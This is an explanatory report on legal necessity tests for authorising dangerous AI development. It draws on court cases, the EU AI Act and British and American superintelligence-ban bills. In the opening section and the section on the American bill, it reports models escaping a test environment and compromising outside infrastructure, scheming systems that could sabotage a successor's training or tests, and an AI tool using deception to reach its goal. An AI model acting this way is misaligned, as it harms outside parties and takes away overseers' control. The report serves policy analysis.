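# Necessity tests for authorising dangerous AI development under legislative review

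## What does it mean to allow dangerous AI development only when it is necessary?

A necessity test is a rule that forbids an activity unless someone shows that a stated aim requires it and that no less dangerous means would achieve that aim. Governments have used such rules for hazardous chemicals, research on dangerous pathogens and surveillance, among other fields. Applied to artificial intelligence, a necessity test would stop a company from building a system that might cause a catastrophe until the company had shown that the work was necessary or, in the strictest wording, "absolutely necessary". A legislature might then review each permission, or periodically review how well the whole arrangement was working.

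As of December 2026, no known AI law or bill allows dangerous development only when it is necessary. The closest proposals either ban a class of system outright or let developers proceed once they have met safety rules. Most of the evidence on how necessity tests work in practice therefore comes from outside AI.

### From training to release

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, which can take months, computers adjust those numbers until the model predicts text, code or images well. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on narrower material) so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Testing overlaps with these changes. Staff and outside evaluators try to find out what the model can do, including whether it can break into computers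 or help someone make a biological weapon, and for some of these tests they use a version without safeguards. The company's employees then start using the model in their own work. Finally, the company may release the model to customers or the public, but some models are never released.

A development programme here means a planned course of training, modification and testing, as distinct from using or releasing the result. An authorisation is a legal permission for one named programme, with limits on its purpose, scale, place and duration. Internal use blurs the distinction between development and use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems inside AI companies that write code, run experiments and can launch training runs. According to the paper, the company keeps fine-tuning these systems, so there is no fixed version to inspect. When employees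 use one model to build the next, that use is also part of development. The extreme case is automated AI research, where AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing and training new AI systems.

Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, though OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.

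In that time, an employee may misuse a version that has no safeguards, or someone may steal the weights. Delaney and colleagues point out that a thief who has a copy can fine-tune away the safety measures. If a regulator later refuses permission to release the model, it will be too late to stop the model from getting out.

A model may also get out by its own actions. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. The cause in Anthropic's case seems to have been a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner over internet access, so a test can do damage outside the laboratory without any plotting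 by the model.

A subtler danger is sabotage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) raises concerns about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. If such a system were set to work on its successor, it could corrupt the successor's training data or the tests meant to catch problems. This is a forecast about more capable systems, and it is weaker ground for a law than the escapes of July 2026. But the harm would be hard to notice and would compound from one model to the next.

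Granting permission in advance is also difficult because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model even if its developer neither sought nor foresaw them. For this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the early proposals for standards and licences, includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them yet. An official who authorises a training run is relying on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and may need to decide again after training, when testers can examine the model itself.

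Most existing duties on AI developers begin at release. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing.

### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers who face a dangerous activity can choose among at least four kinds of rule, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

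Under a flat prohibition, no one can get permission, whatever the circumstances. For example, airline passengers may not smoke on board, and the crew will not make an exception for someone with a very good reason.

Doctors apply something close to a necessity test when they consider a CT scan of a pregnant woman's abdomen. They usually avoid the scan because of the radiation, but they will order one if they need a diagnosis and neither ultrasound nor magnetic resonance imaging would provide it in time.

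A safety standard is a rule that permits an activity when its risk is low enough. In the annual roadworthiness test for cars, for example, the examiner checks the brakes and lights but does not consider whether the owner could have taken the bus instead.

When a town council weighs the costs and benefits of a bypass, it compares the time saved and accidents avoided with the expense, noise and lost fields. It builds the road if the benefits are larger.

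Let *R* be the risk of a development programme, measured as expected harm, and *B* its expected benefit in the same units. Under a safety standard, the regulator permits the programme if *R* is below some fixed limit *L*. Under a weighing of costs and benefits, the regulator permits it if *B* is greater than *R*. Under a necessity test, the regulator permits it if the law recognises its aim and every other means either fails to achieve that aim or carries a risk at least as large as *R*. The regulator does not consider *L* or *B* in this test. Under a flat prohibition, the regulator refuses the programme whatever the values of *R*, *B* and *L*.

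A necessity test alone does not limit how much risk a programme can pose. It would allow a programme with a one-in-ten chance of disaster if nothing safer would achieve the aim, and reject one with a tiny risk if an existing model would do the same job with even less risk. Legislators who want a limit have to add one, for instance by also requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the programme is safe enough in its particular setting.

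Current AI proposals mostly use rules other than necessity tests. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British campaign group's draft of May 2026, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence outright, defining it by a system's capability to overpower or sideline the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A developer charged with deliberately breaking the ban could not argue in defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind". The American counterpart would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has written its rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's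 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses the language of a safety standard, describing the agency's task as ensuring "safe and secure" development and deployment.

The British draft contains one necessity requirement, which applies to the government. Before a minister can require AI developers to take precautions, the minister must set out evidence that those precautions restrict no more activity than the identified threats require. This is the more usual arrangement in a liberal legal system, where people are free to act and the state must justify interfering. A necessity test for dangerous AI development would instead place the burden of proof on the developer. Development above some level of danger would be unlawful by default, and would remain so if the evidence left its necessity in doubt.

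### Strict wording, permissive form

In everyday speech, "necessary" can mean anything from indispensable to merely useful. People say that they need a car for work when they mean that the bus is slow. A decision-maker applying the word alone may shift from the strict meaning to a looser one without noticing. Adding "absolutely" is meant to rule out the looser meanings. Greater speed or a lower price is then no reason to authorise the more dangerous programme if a smaller model, an existing model or a team of human experts would achieve the aim at lower risk.

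Even a test of absolute necessity is a permissive test, meaning a rule that opens a forbidden activity to those who meet a condition. Adopting one means accepting that some dangerous programmes should go ahead. Under ControlAI's ban, a company could not build a superintelligence even if its case for doing so were unanswerable. Under a test of absolute necessity, the same company would get authorisation if the law said officials *must* grant it once the condition is met, and would have a strong claim to it if the law said they *may*. A strict test could still lead to many permissions, depending on how many applicants can meet the condition and how carefully anyone checks.

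The strictness of a necessity test also depends a good deal on who states the aim. If a company asks to train a model for finding security flaws in hospital software, officials could refuse because existing models and human testers already find such flaws. But the company could instead describe its aim as finding those flaws before any hostile state's AI can. Existing tools may well be too slow for that, so the programme starts to look indispensable, though the model and its dangers have not changed. The word "absolutely" limits which means are allowed for a given aim, but it does not limit the aim. A statute that lets applicants choose the aim probably loses most of its strictness, and this is the strongest reason for legislators to list the permitted aims themselves.

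### Who decides, who reviews and who enforces

Legislative review is any power that a parliament or congress has over an authorisation. It comes in three forms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the legislature does nothing.

- **Prior approval:** nothing may begin until the legislature has voted for it. If the legislature does nothing, the programme does not start.
- **Disapproval procedure:** the decision stands unless the legislature votes against it within a set time. If the legislature does nothing, the programme goes ahead.
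- **Report:** the government tells the legislature what it has authorised, or how the system is working. Members can ask questions, hold hearings or change the law, but the authorisation does not depend on a vote.

Legislatures often fail to act because they have crowded timetables and many ways to delay a vote, so what happens by default when they do not act may matter more than their formal power. Each form of review can apply to a single authorisation or to the general rules under which officials grant authorisations. ControlAI's draft uses two of the three forms, approval and reporting, for general rules. Ministers would need Parliament's approval to extend the list of AI capabilities that the draft treats as warning signs of superintelligence. They would also have to lay their reasoning on precautions before Parliament and revisit it at least every six months.

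Arguments about "oversight" often fail to distinguish reviewing from deciding and enforcing. In most systems a minister, an agency or an expert commission reads the application, tests the claim that no less dangerous alternative exists, and grants or refuses the authorisation. The legislature reviews that decision, and courts may separately review whether it was lawful. A parliament cannot monitor a data centre, so inspectors check whether the company has stayed within its limits, and prosecutors and courts deal with a company that has not. Prior approval weakens this separation, because a legislature that must vote before anything begins becomes one of the deciders. Someone else may then have to review the decision.

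### The position in December 2026

Legislators are considering this question because of the summer's escapes, and the autumn's elections have given some of them more power to act. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British ban in the House of Commons. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American one on 23 and 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither is close to becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Burnham has since warned MPs of a "tipping point" and proposed international safeguards to be agreed at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according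 to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In Washington, Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress begins in January 2027. President Trump opposes binding rules, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to defeat a filibuster, but that strong rules could not get the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto at today's level of concern. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists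 the leading proposals in Congress as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Members have not agreed which of these should go into a final bill.

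## What does the law mean by "absolutely necessary"?

The phrase "absolutely necessary" has a long history in two areas of law. The US Constitution uses it to limit the fees that states charge for inspecting imports and exports. The European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, uses it to limit killing by police and soldiers. Judges in both areas have had to decide how the phrase differs from "necessary", and their decisions are probably the best guide to how a court would read it in an AI statute.

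### Inspection fees in the United States

In the 1780s, American states with ports taxed goods on their way to neighbouring states. The Constitution of 1787 forbade states to tax imports or exports without the consent of Congress. It made one exception, for charges "absolutely necessary" to carry out a state's inspection laws, under which officials checked goods such as flour, fish and tobacco before sale or shipment. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Import-Export Clause*, George Mason of Virginia asked for the exception, and James Madison agreed on condition that Congress could revise and control the state laws. On the convention's last working day, a drafting committee added the words "absolutely necessary", which appear nowhere else in the Constitution.

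Under this clause, a state that wants to charge more than its inspections require must first get approval from Congress. A state that claims to charge only what is absolutely necessary can start collecting at once, and its law stands unless Congress changes it. This gave states a good reason to describe their taxes as inspection fees, so the drafters required them to hand any surplus to the federal Treasury.

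Congress made little use of its power, at least in the early years. The first Congress ordered ships to obey state inspection laws and told customs officers to enforce them. It did not change those laws or claim any surplus, as the Heritage Foundation notes.

Traders who thought a fee too high went to court instead. Henry Neilson imported hides from Mexico through Brownsville, Texas, where the county inspector charged him six to ten cents a hide. In *Neilson v. Garza* (1876), Justice Joseph Bradley, sitting in the federal Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Texas, said judges would decide whether the Texas law was really an inspection law, because a disguised tax would be void. If it was an inspection law, only Congress could decide whether the fee was excessive. Bradley reasoned that the state legislature had already considered the amount, and that if juries reconsidered it in every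 case, the same law might be constitutional one day and unconstitutional the next.

The inspector did little more than record who had imported the hides, when, and with what brands. Bradley said this was inspection, though he declined to call it necessary or expedient, and he dismissed the case. His division of labour between the courts and Congress was clear in principle, but it left Neilson with a constitutional limit that no court would apply and that Congress showed no sign of applying.

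The U.S. Supreme Court left the point open in an 1883 tobacco case. In 1898, in *Patapsco Guano Company v. North Carolina Board of Agriculture*, it quoted Bradley at length but still checked the figures. North Carolina charged 25 cents a ton to inspect fertiliser. The Court compared the receipts with the cost of chemical analyses, inspectors' salaries, tags and other expenses. With two justices dissenting, it upheld the charge because any excess over these costs was too small to suggest bad faith.

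By 1914 the U.S. Supreme Court had abandoned Bradley's position. Maryland charged a cent a bushel to inspect oysters. In 1910 it collected about $43,700 and paid its inspectors about $15,000. The rest went to a fund that paid for boats to police Chesapeake Bay. In *Foote v. Maryland* (1914), the Court held that judges have a duty to decide whether such a fee is excessive, since the Constitution limits it in "unusual and emphatic terms". If a state uses the same fee to pay for inspection and other work, it must show that the fee does not materially exceed the cost of inspection. Maryland could not, and the Court struck down the charge. The Court later struck down Washington State's petroleum fees, which had raised over $335,000 in ten years, because the state had spent only about $80,000 of that on expenses.

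The last two cases concerned trade between states. The Court had confined the Import-Export Clause to foreign trade in 1868, so the judges borrowed the clause's standard to apply a separate rule that protects interstate commerce.

Even in the oyster case, the Court was more lenient than the word "absolutely" suggests. It would presume that the legislature's fee was reasonable, avoid any "nice calculation" of costs, and intervene only if the fee was "obviously and largely" more than inspection required. It struck down a fee of nearly three times the cost of inspection, but would have upheld one slightly above cost. The strictness of a necessity test therefore depends on both its wording and how closely the reviewer looks. These fees were unusually easy to review because Maryland published what it collected and what it spent. A court would have no such accounts to check when reviewing an AI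 company's claim that no safer model would do the job.

### Necessary for a bank

The best-known comparison of "necessary" with "absolutely necessary" comes from a dispute over a national bank that Congress had chartered and Maryland had taxed. Maryland argued that Congress had no power to create a bank, because the Constitution let it pass only laws that were "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers, and the government could tax and borrow without a bank.

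Chief Justice John Marshall rejected this argument for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). He wrote that "necessary" often means no more than useful or convenient in ordinary use, and that things can be more or less necessary. The drafters had written "absolutely necessary" for state inspection charges but only "necessary" for the powers of Congress, so he reasoned that they must have understood that "absolutely" changed the meaning. Congress could therefore choose any appropriate means to a legitimate end, without proving that it was the only one.

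If an AI statute used "necessary" alone, a court might therefore read it as "useful". The risk may be small. Marshall chose the loose reading partly because the strict one would have almost destroyed a legislature's freedom to choose its means. A company seeking an exemption from a prohibition has no comparable claim to freedom of choice, and a court might read "necessary" more strictly against it. But legislators who want the strict meaning can avoid the argument by writing "absolutely necessary".

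### Three wordings in European human rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights if they can justify doing so, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that they have gone too far. The justification a government must give depends on the right and on how severe the restriction is.

The most lenient of the three wordings is "necessary in a democratic society", which applies to restrictions on free expression and private life, among other rights. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which CRIN's *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* describes as a book for children aged 12 and above that contained information about sex. British police seized copies, and the courts convicted him of an obscenity offence. The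 government defended the seizure and conviction as necessary to protect morals.

The European Court of Human Rights read "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but stricter than "admissible" or "ordinary", a reading it later restated in *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*. A government has to show a "pressing social need". The Court also gave national authorities some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, reasoning that they know their own societies better than an international judge does. Britain won, although the book was on open sale in most of Europe.

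Mosler (1976) dissented in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* because he was not convinced that the measures were necessary. The police had missed most of the first printing, which readers went on to buy, so the seizure had done little to protect anyone. His objection applies to any necessity test, because a measure that hardly advances its aim cannot be necessary for it, even if no alternative would work better.

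The Court has used the stricter phrase "strictly necessary" for secret surveillance, and the EU's AI Act also uses it for live facial recognition by the police. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two staff members of a watchdog organisation challenged a law that let an anti-terrorism police unit, with only the justice minister's approval, secretly search homes, open letters and monitor electronic communications. The Court held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and in the individual operation, to obtain vital intelligence.

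Hungary lost, even though its law already limited these methods to intelligence that officers could not obtain in any other way. The law did not require the unit to give the minister evidence for its request, so no one could properly assess whether the surveillance was needed. The Court also doubted that a politician was the right person to make that assessment and preferred a judge. The minister reported to a parliamentary committee at least twice a year, but the committee did not seem to have detailed access to the relevant documents, and the Court was not persuaded that its scrutiny affected operations. One obvious model for AI is a necessity test in which a minister decides and parliament receives reports, but that arrangement was not enough in this case.

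### The shootings in Gibraltar

"Absolutely necessary" is the Convention's strictest wording, and it applies to lethal force. Under Article 2, police or soldiers may use lethal force only if it is no more than absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. The leading case is *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1995).

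In early March 1988 the British authorities expected a unit of the Provisional IRA to bomb a changing-of-the-guard ceremony in Gibraltar. They sent soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS) to help the local police make arrests. Their written orders contained a necessity test. The soldiers could open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to endanger life and there was no other way to prevent it.

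At a midnight briefing, intelligence officers said the three suspects would almost certainly be armed and would bring the bomb across the border hidden in a car. They thought it unlikely that the suspects would first park an empty car to reserve a space. The soldiers left convinced that the bomb would be a "button job", which a suspect could set off by radio by pressing a button, though police officers at the briefing remembered hearing about timers as well. Soldier E, who commanded the attack group, later said they had discussed how a button job made it more likely that they would have to shoot to kill.

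On 6 March the soldiers shot Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage dead in the street. They said afterwards they had thought the suspects were reaching for detonators. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator. The car they had parked near the ceremony ground contained no bomb and was there to hold a parking space. Police later found the explosives and timers in Spain.

The judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot, and had good reason to believe it given what their superiors had told them. If the Court had considered only the moment of firing, Britain would probably have won. But the Court applied a "stricter and more compelling test" than the one for lesser restrictions, and examined how the authorities had planned and controlled the whole operation.

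By ten votes to nine, the Court found that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the Gibraltar border but let them in. Britain replied that it had lacked the evidence to hold them, but the majority thought this mattered less than the danger of letting suspected bombers in. The authorities had also not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. Tan (1995) notes in *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*, a law report in The Independent, that the Court considered this failure together with the soldiers' training to use lethal force. Soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead needed more reliable information than these soldiers received.

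The nine dissenters accepted the majority's interpretation of Article 2 but disagreed about how it applied to the facts, so even the strictest possible wording did not produce agreement on what was absolutely necessary. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues (1995) warned against judging the operation with hindsight, because the authorities had been working from incomplete information about people who were trying to deceive them. The objection is serious, and the vote could easily have gone the other way.

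Under the majority's approach, a government cannot rely on a necessity that its own earlier choices created. The soldiers may have had no safer option by the time they fired, but their commanders had had several in the preceding days. A court that took the same approach to AI could ask a developer why it had not started on a safer method two years earlier, when there was still time for that method to work.

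The Court has since relaxed the test for emergencies. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), which arose from the siege of a Moscow theatre, it accepted the authorities' decision to pump gas into the building before storming it. According to LawTeacher's study note *McCann and Others v UK*, the Court reasoned that judges may depart from the rigorous standard when officials act under time pressure and have minimal control of events. The Court still found against Russia over the planning of the rescue and the medical care for hostages. A training programme differs greatly from a siege because it takes months to prepare, but an applicant who claims to be in a race with a hostile state will describe the situation as an emergency. Legislators could specify in the statute, in advance, whether that argument counts.

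These rulings also came long after the event. The Gibraltar judgment came seven and a half years later, and the Court ordered Britain to pay £38,700 in costs but awarded no damages. The judges knew by then that there had been no bomb in the car. An official deciding whether to authorise an AI programme would have to ask the same questions about planning and alternatives without knowing the outcome.

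### The elements of the test

No court has listed every element of the test, but these cases contain six. The words "strictly" and "absolutely" tighten some of them more than others.

1. A permitted aim. Under "necessary in a democratic society", the aims are as broad as protecting morals. "Strictly necessary" narrows them, for surveillance, to safeguarding democratic institutions and obtaining vital intelligence in a particular operation. "Absolutely necessary" is tied to three purposes in the Convention and to only one in the US Constitution. In both documents the narrowing comes from the list of aims and not from the word "absolutely".

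2. A real contribution to that aim. All the wordings require this, though *Handyside* suggests that under the most lenient one a weak contribution may be enough. "Strictly necessary" raises the requirement, since the intelligence has to be vital as well as useful.

3. No less dangerous alternative. "Absolutely" makes the largest difference here. Under plain "necessary", a measure need not be indispensable, so a milder option counts against it without always defeating it. Under "absolutely necessary", a milder option that would have worked is decisive, and *McCann* extends the search to options that were available earlier.

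4. The smallest sufficient extent. Maryland could charge for inspecting oysters but could not add the cost of its patrol boats. When one state banned the import of certain cattle for part of each year, the U.S. Supreme Court held that it could keep out diseased animals but could not interfere with trade beyond what was "absolutely necessary for self-protection". For an AI programme, the equivalent would be limits on the model's size, its tools and the number of people with access to it. "Absolutely" tightens this element too, although the American courts allowed some margin on fees.

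5. Evidence. *Szabó and Vissy* tightens this element most clearly, since Hungary lost largely because its minister could approve a request without supporting material. *McCann* adds that decision-makers must allow for the possibility that their evidence is wrong, and must allow more for it when a mistake would be fatal.

6. A burden of proof on whoever claims necessity. In Strasbourg the government has to justify itself, and in *McCann* it lost because the majority was not persuaded that the killings had been absolutely necessary. American judges started from the opposite presumption, that the legislature's fee was reasonable, and shifted the burden to the state only when it had mixed inspection with other costs. The phrase "absolutely necessary" was the same in both places, so it evidently does not settle who bears the burden. An AI statute would have to say so separately.

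The Strasbourg court also requires lethal force to be strictly proportionate to its aim. Police may not shoot a fleeing shoplifter who threatens no one, even if arrest is a permitted aim and he would otherwise escape. A necessity test alone would not rule this out. Legislators who borrowed "absolutely necessary" from the Convention might expect it to include proportionality, but an American court could look instead to the inspection cases, where the judges compared fees with costs and did not ask whether the inspections were worth having.

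## What do AI laws and bills require before a dangerous system is built or used?

The clearest necessity test in AI law applies to police use of live facial recognition. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which lists prohibited uses of AI, allows police to use it in public places only when it is "strictly necessary" for one of a few listed aims. The companies that build the technology do not have to show that anyone needs it.

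The bills and proposals of 2025 and 2026 deal with systems that could do far more damage. They mostly rely on bans, safety rules, testing programmes and company charters. Where they include a necessity test, it restrains the government rather than the developer.

### Live facial recognition in Europe

A live facial recognition system compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has forbidden police to use one in public places, except for three aims:

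- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime, from a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

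Suppose that someone has abducted a child, and detectives think he will take her through a railway station. Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, they can use live facial recognition to find her only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Each country may adopt all, part or none of this exception to the Article's ban, and in a country that adopts none, the ban applies even to the search for the child.

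If there is a national law, the police must assess how the system would affect people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then send a reasoned request to a judge or to an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The judge or authority can approve the request only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The approval must also limit the duration, area and people sought to what is strictly necessary, so a search for the missing child might cover only that child, at one station, for one afternoon.

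In an urgent case the police can start using the system before they have approval, provided they ask for it within 24 hours. The Act's preamble limits this to cases when they could not have got approval beforehand. If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The police also notify two national regulators of each use. The regulators report every year to the European Commission, which publishes combined figures.

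These rules require someone independent to make the decision and the police to supply evidence, which addresses two criticisms that the European Court of Human Rights made of Hungary's surveillance law. They also contain most of the elements that the human rights cases require. Legislators listed the permitted aims, so a police force cannot pass the test just by how it describes its aim. The rules also require proportionality, so the police have to consider how much harm would result from not using the system and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned.

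Article 5 is less explicit about alternatives. It does not direct the judge to ask whether phone records or more officers at the station would find the child just as well. A judge with only an hour to decide might not read that question into "strictly necessary", as a careful judge would.

The national parliament first decides whether the country's police should have the exception. The Act gives it no role after that. It does not vote on individual uses, and the annual reports go to the Commission.

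The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. Most of the bans in Article 5 cover selling a system as well as using it, but the ban on live facial recognition covers only its use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is risky if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce any serious risks, but does not need permission.

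Article 5 would also be hard to copy directly for AI development, because it covers something the police can largely undo by turning off a camera and deleting the matches. If a judge refused approval 24 hours into a training run, the developer could delete its own copy of the model, but not a copy that someone had already stolen.

### The British ban, clause by clause

ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), the day before Alex Sobel was due to present the bill to Parliament. The definition of superintelligence in Sobel's bill, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches ControlAI's May draft except that "capability" replaces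 "capabilities". The law firm's summary of the offences, the controls on earlier-stage systems and the duty to seek an international ban also matches the draft. The draft is therefore probably a good guide to the bill, and the clause numbers here come from it.

Clause 7 makes it a crime to work intentionally towards a superintelligence, or to do work that recklessly risks producing one. It also covers work designed to improve any of four dangerous skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company can be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

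If the company that wants to find flaws in hospital software trained a model to autonomously break into hospital systems, it would be deliberately improving one of the four skills. Under clause 7(3), it could not argue in its defence that it meant to protect hospitals. It would be guilty even if it could prove that no existing tool could find the flaws.

But clause 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence. A developer acts recklessly if it fails to consider a substantial risk, or goes ahead despite one, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have done so. The draft does not rule out a developer charged with recklessness arguing that a reasonable person would have gone ahead because the work was badly needed and nothing safer was available. A jury could therefore end up applying something like a necessity test, but only after the developer had taken the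 risk.

Clause 14 separately bans automated AI research, with the same penalties. The ban covers work meant to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

This makes the ban narrower than it first appears. If an AI system proposes 50 experiments and a researcher approves the list before the system runs them, the system is probably not acting with material autonomy, and the work is lawful under clause 14. If the system chooses the next 50 overnight and starts them by itself, the company is breaking the law. To stay lawful, the company needs human approval at each stage, but nobody has to show that the research is needed.

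The draft does not specify how carefully the researcher must read the list. Its definition of the four dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no equivalent wording for automated research. A company might therefore satisfy clause 14 by having an employee click "approve" without reading the list carefully. Legislators could fix this by repeating the phrase for automated research.

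Clauses 11 and 16 apply these bans to the Crown, meaning the British government, including the armed forces and intelligence services. A defence ministry might be the most persuasive applicant under a necessity test, since it can cite a foreign threat and keep the evidence secret, but under the draft it could not get permission either. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts military and national security uses. The British ban might still be hard to enforce against the government, because the draft does not say that its clauses on inspections and penalties bind the Crown, and British courts usually presume that a statute does not.

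### A necessity test for the minister

Clause 29 contains the draft's fullest necessity test. It lets the Home Secretary issue emergency directions ordering a developer to stop or change an activity, even if the developer has broken no law. To issue one, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that one of the four skills in a system has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary to prevent or reduce the risk.

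The minister must set out the evidence and grounds for a direction and name the activities or equipment it affects. A direction lasts for at most six months. The minister can renew it any number of times, but only after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Parliament does not vote on renewals, and the minister does not have to give it a statement when first issuing a direction.

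This test is fairly mild, because the minister only has to "have regard to" whether less restrictive measures would be adequate. Adequate alternatives count against the direction but do not automatically defeat it. The European Court of Human Rights treats milder options similarly when a government only has to show that something is "necessary in a democratic society". The test for an ordinary suspension notice under clause 26 is milder still. The minister must reasonably believe that someone has broken or is likely to break the law, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. Clause 26 does not mention milder measures or set a maximum duration.

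Clause 29 of the draft sets requirements for a minister who wants to stop dangerous work. Applied to a company that wants to do such work, the same requirements would provide much of a necessity test. The company would have to state its grounds and evidence, name the systems and equipment it wanted to use, and accept a time limit. It would get an extension only after a fresh review and a statement to Parliament. Developers of dangerous systems don't face these requirements because the draft has no permission for them to apply for.

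Parliament has more control over the general rules. A minister needs its approval to extend the ban on automated AI research to another kind of research, or to add to the four skills. Most other regulations under the draft take effect unless Parliament disapproves them. These include the rules on what precautions developers must take, so the most technical and perhaps most important rules could take effect without a debate.

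Most private members' bills fail because they lack government support and parliamentary time, Pinsent Masons notes. The government will not back this bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

### The American ban and pause

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a system of permissions for other advanced AI. Sources disagree about when they introduced it, but the later dates, 23 September 2026 in the Senate and 24 September in the House, are almost certainly right. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming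 legislation". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill still had no number when the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their early summary covered any system that could match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, which might have included some models already on sale. The release that accompanied the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that *exceed* human abilities across *most* domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

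But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a much broader category. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute have already disclosed cases of models acting unexpectedly. In one, Pinsent Masons reports, an AI tool used deception to reach its objective. Read literally, the ban could therefore apply to some existing systems, depending on how the new department interpreted it. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets AI models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is close to the British ban on automated AI research.

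The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same number the EU uses, though the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning one of these systems during the pause, or deploying one that was not already public. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules.

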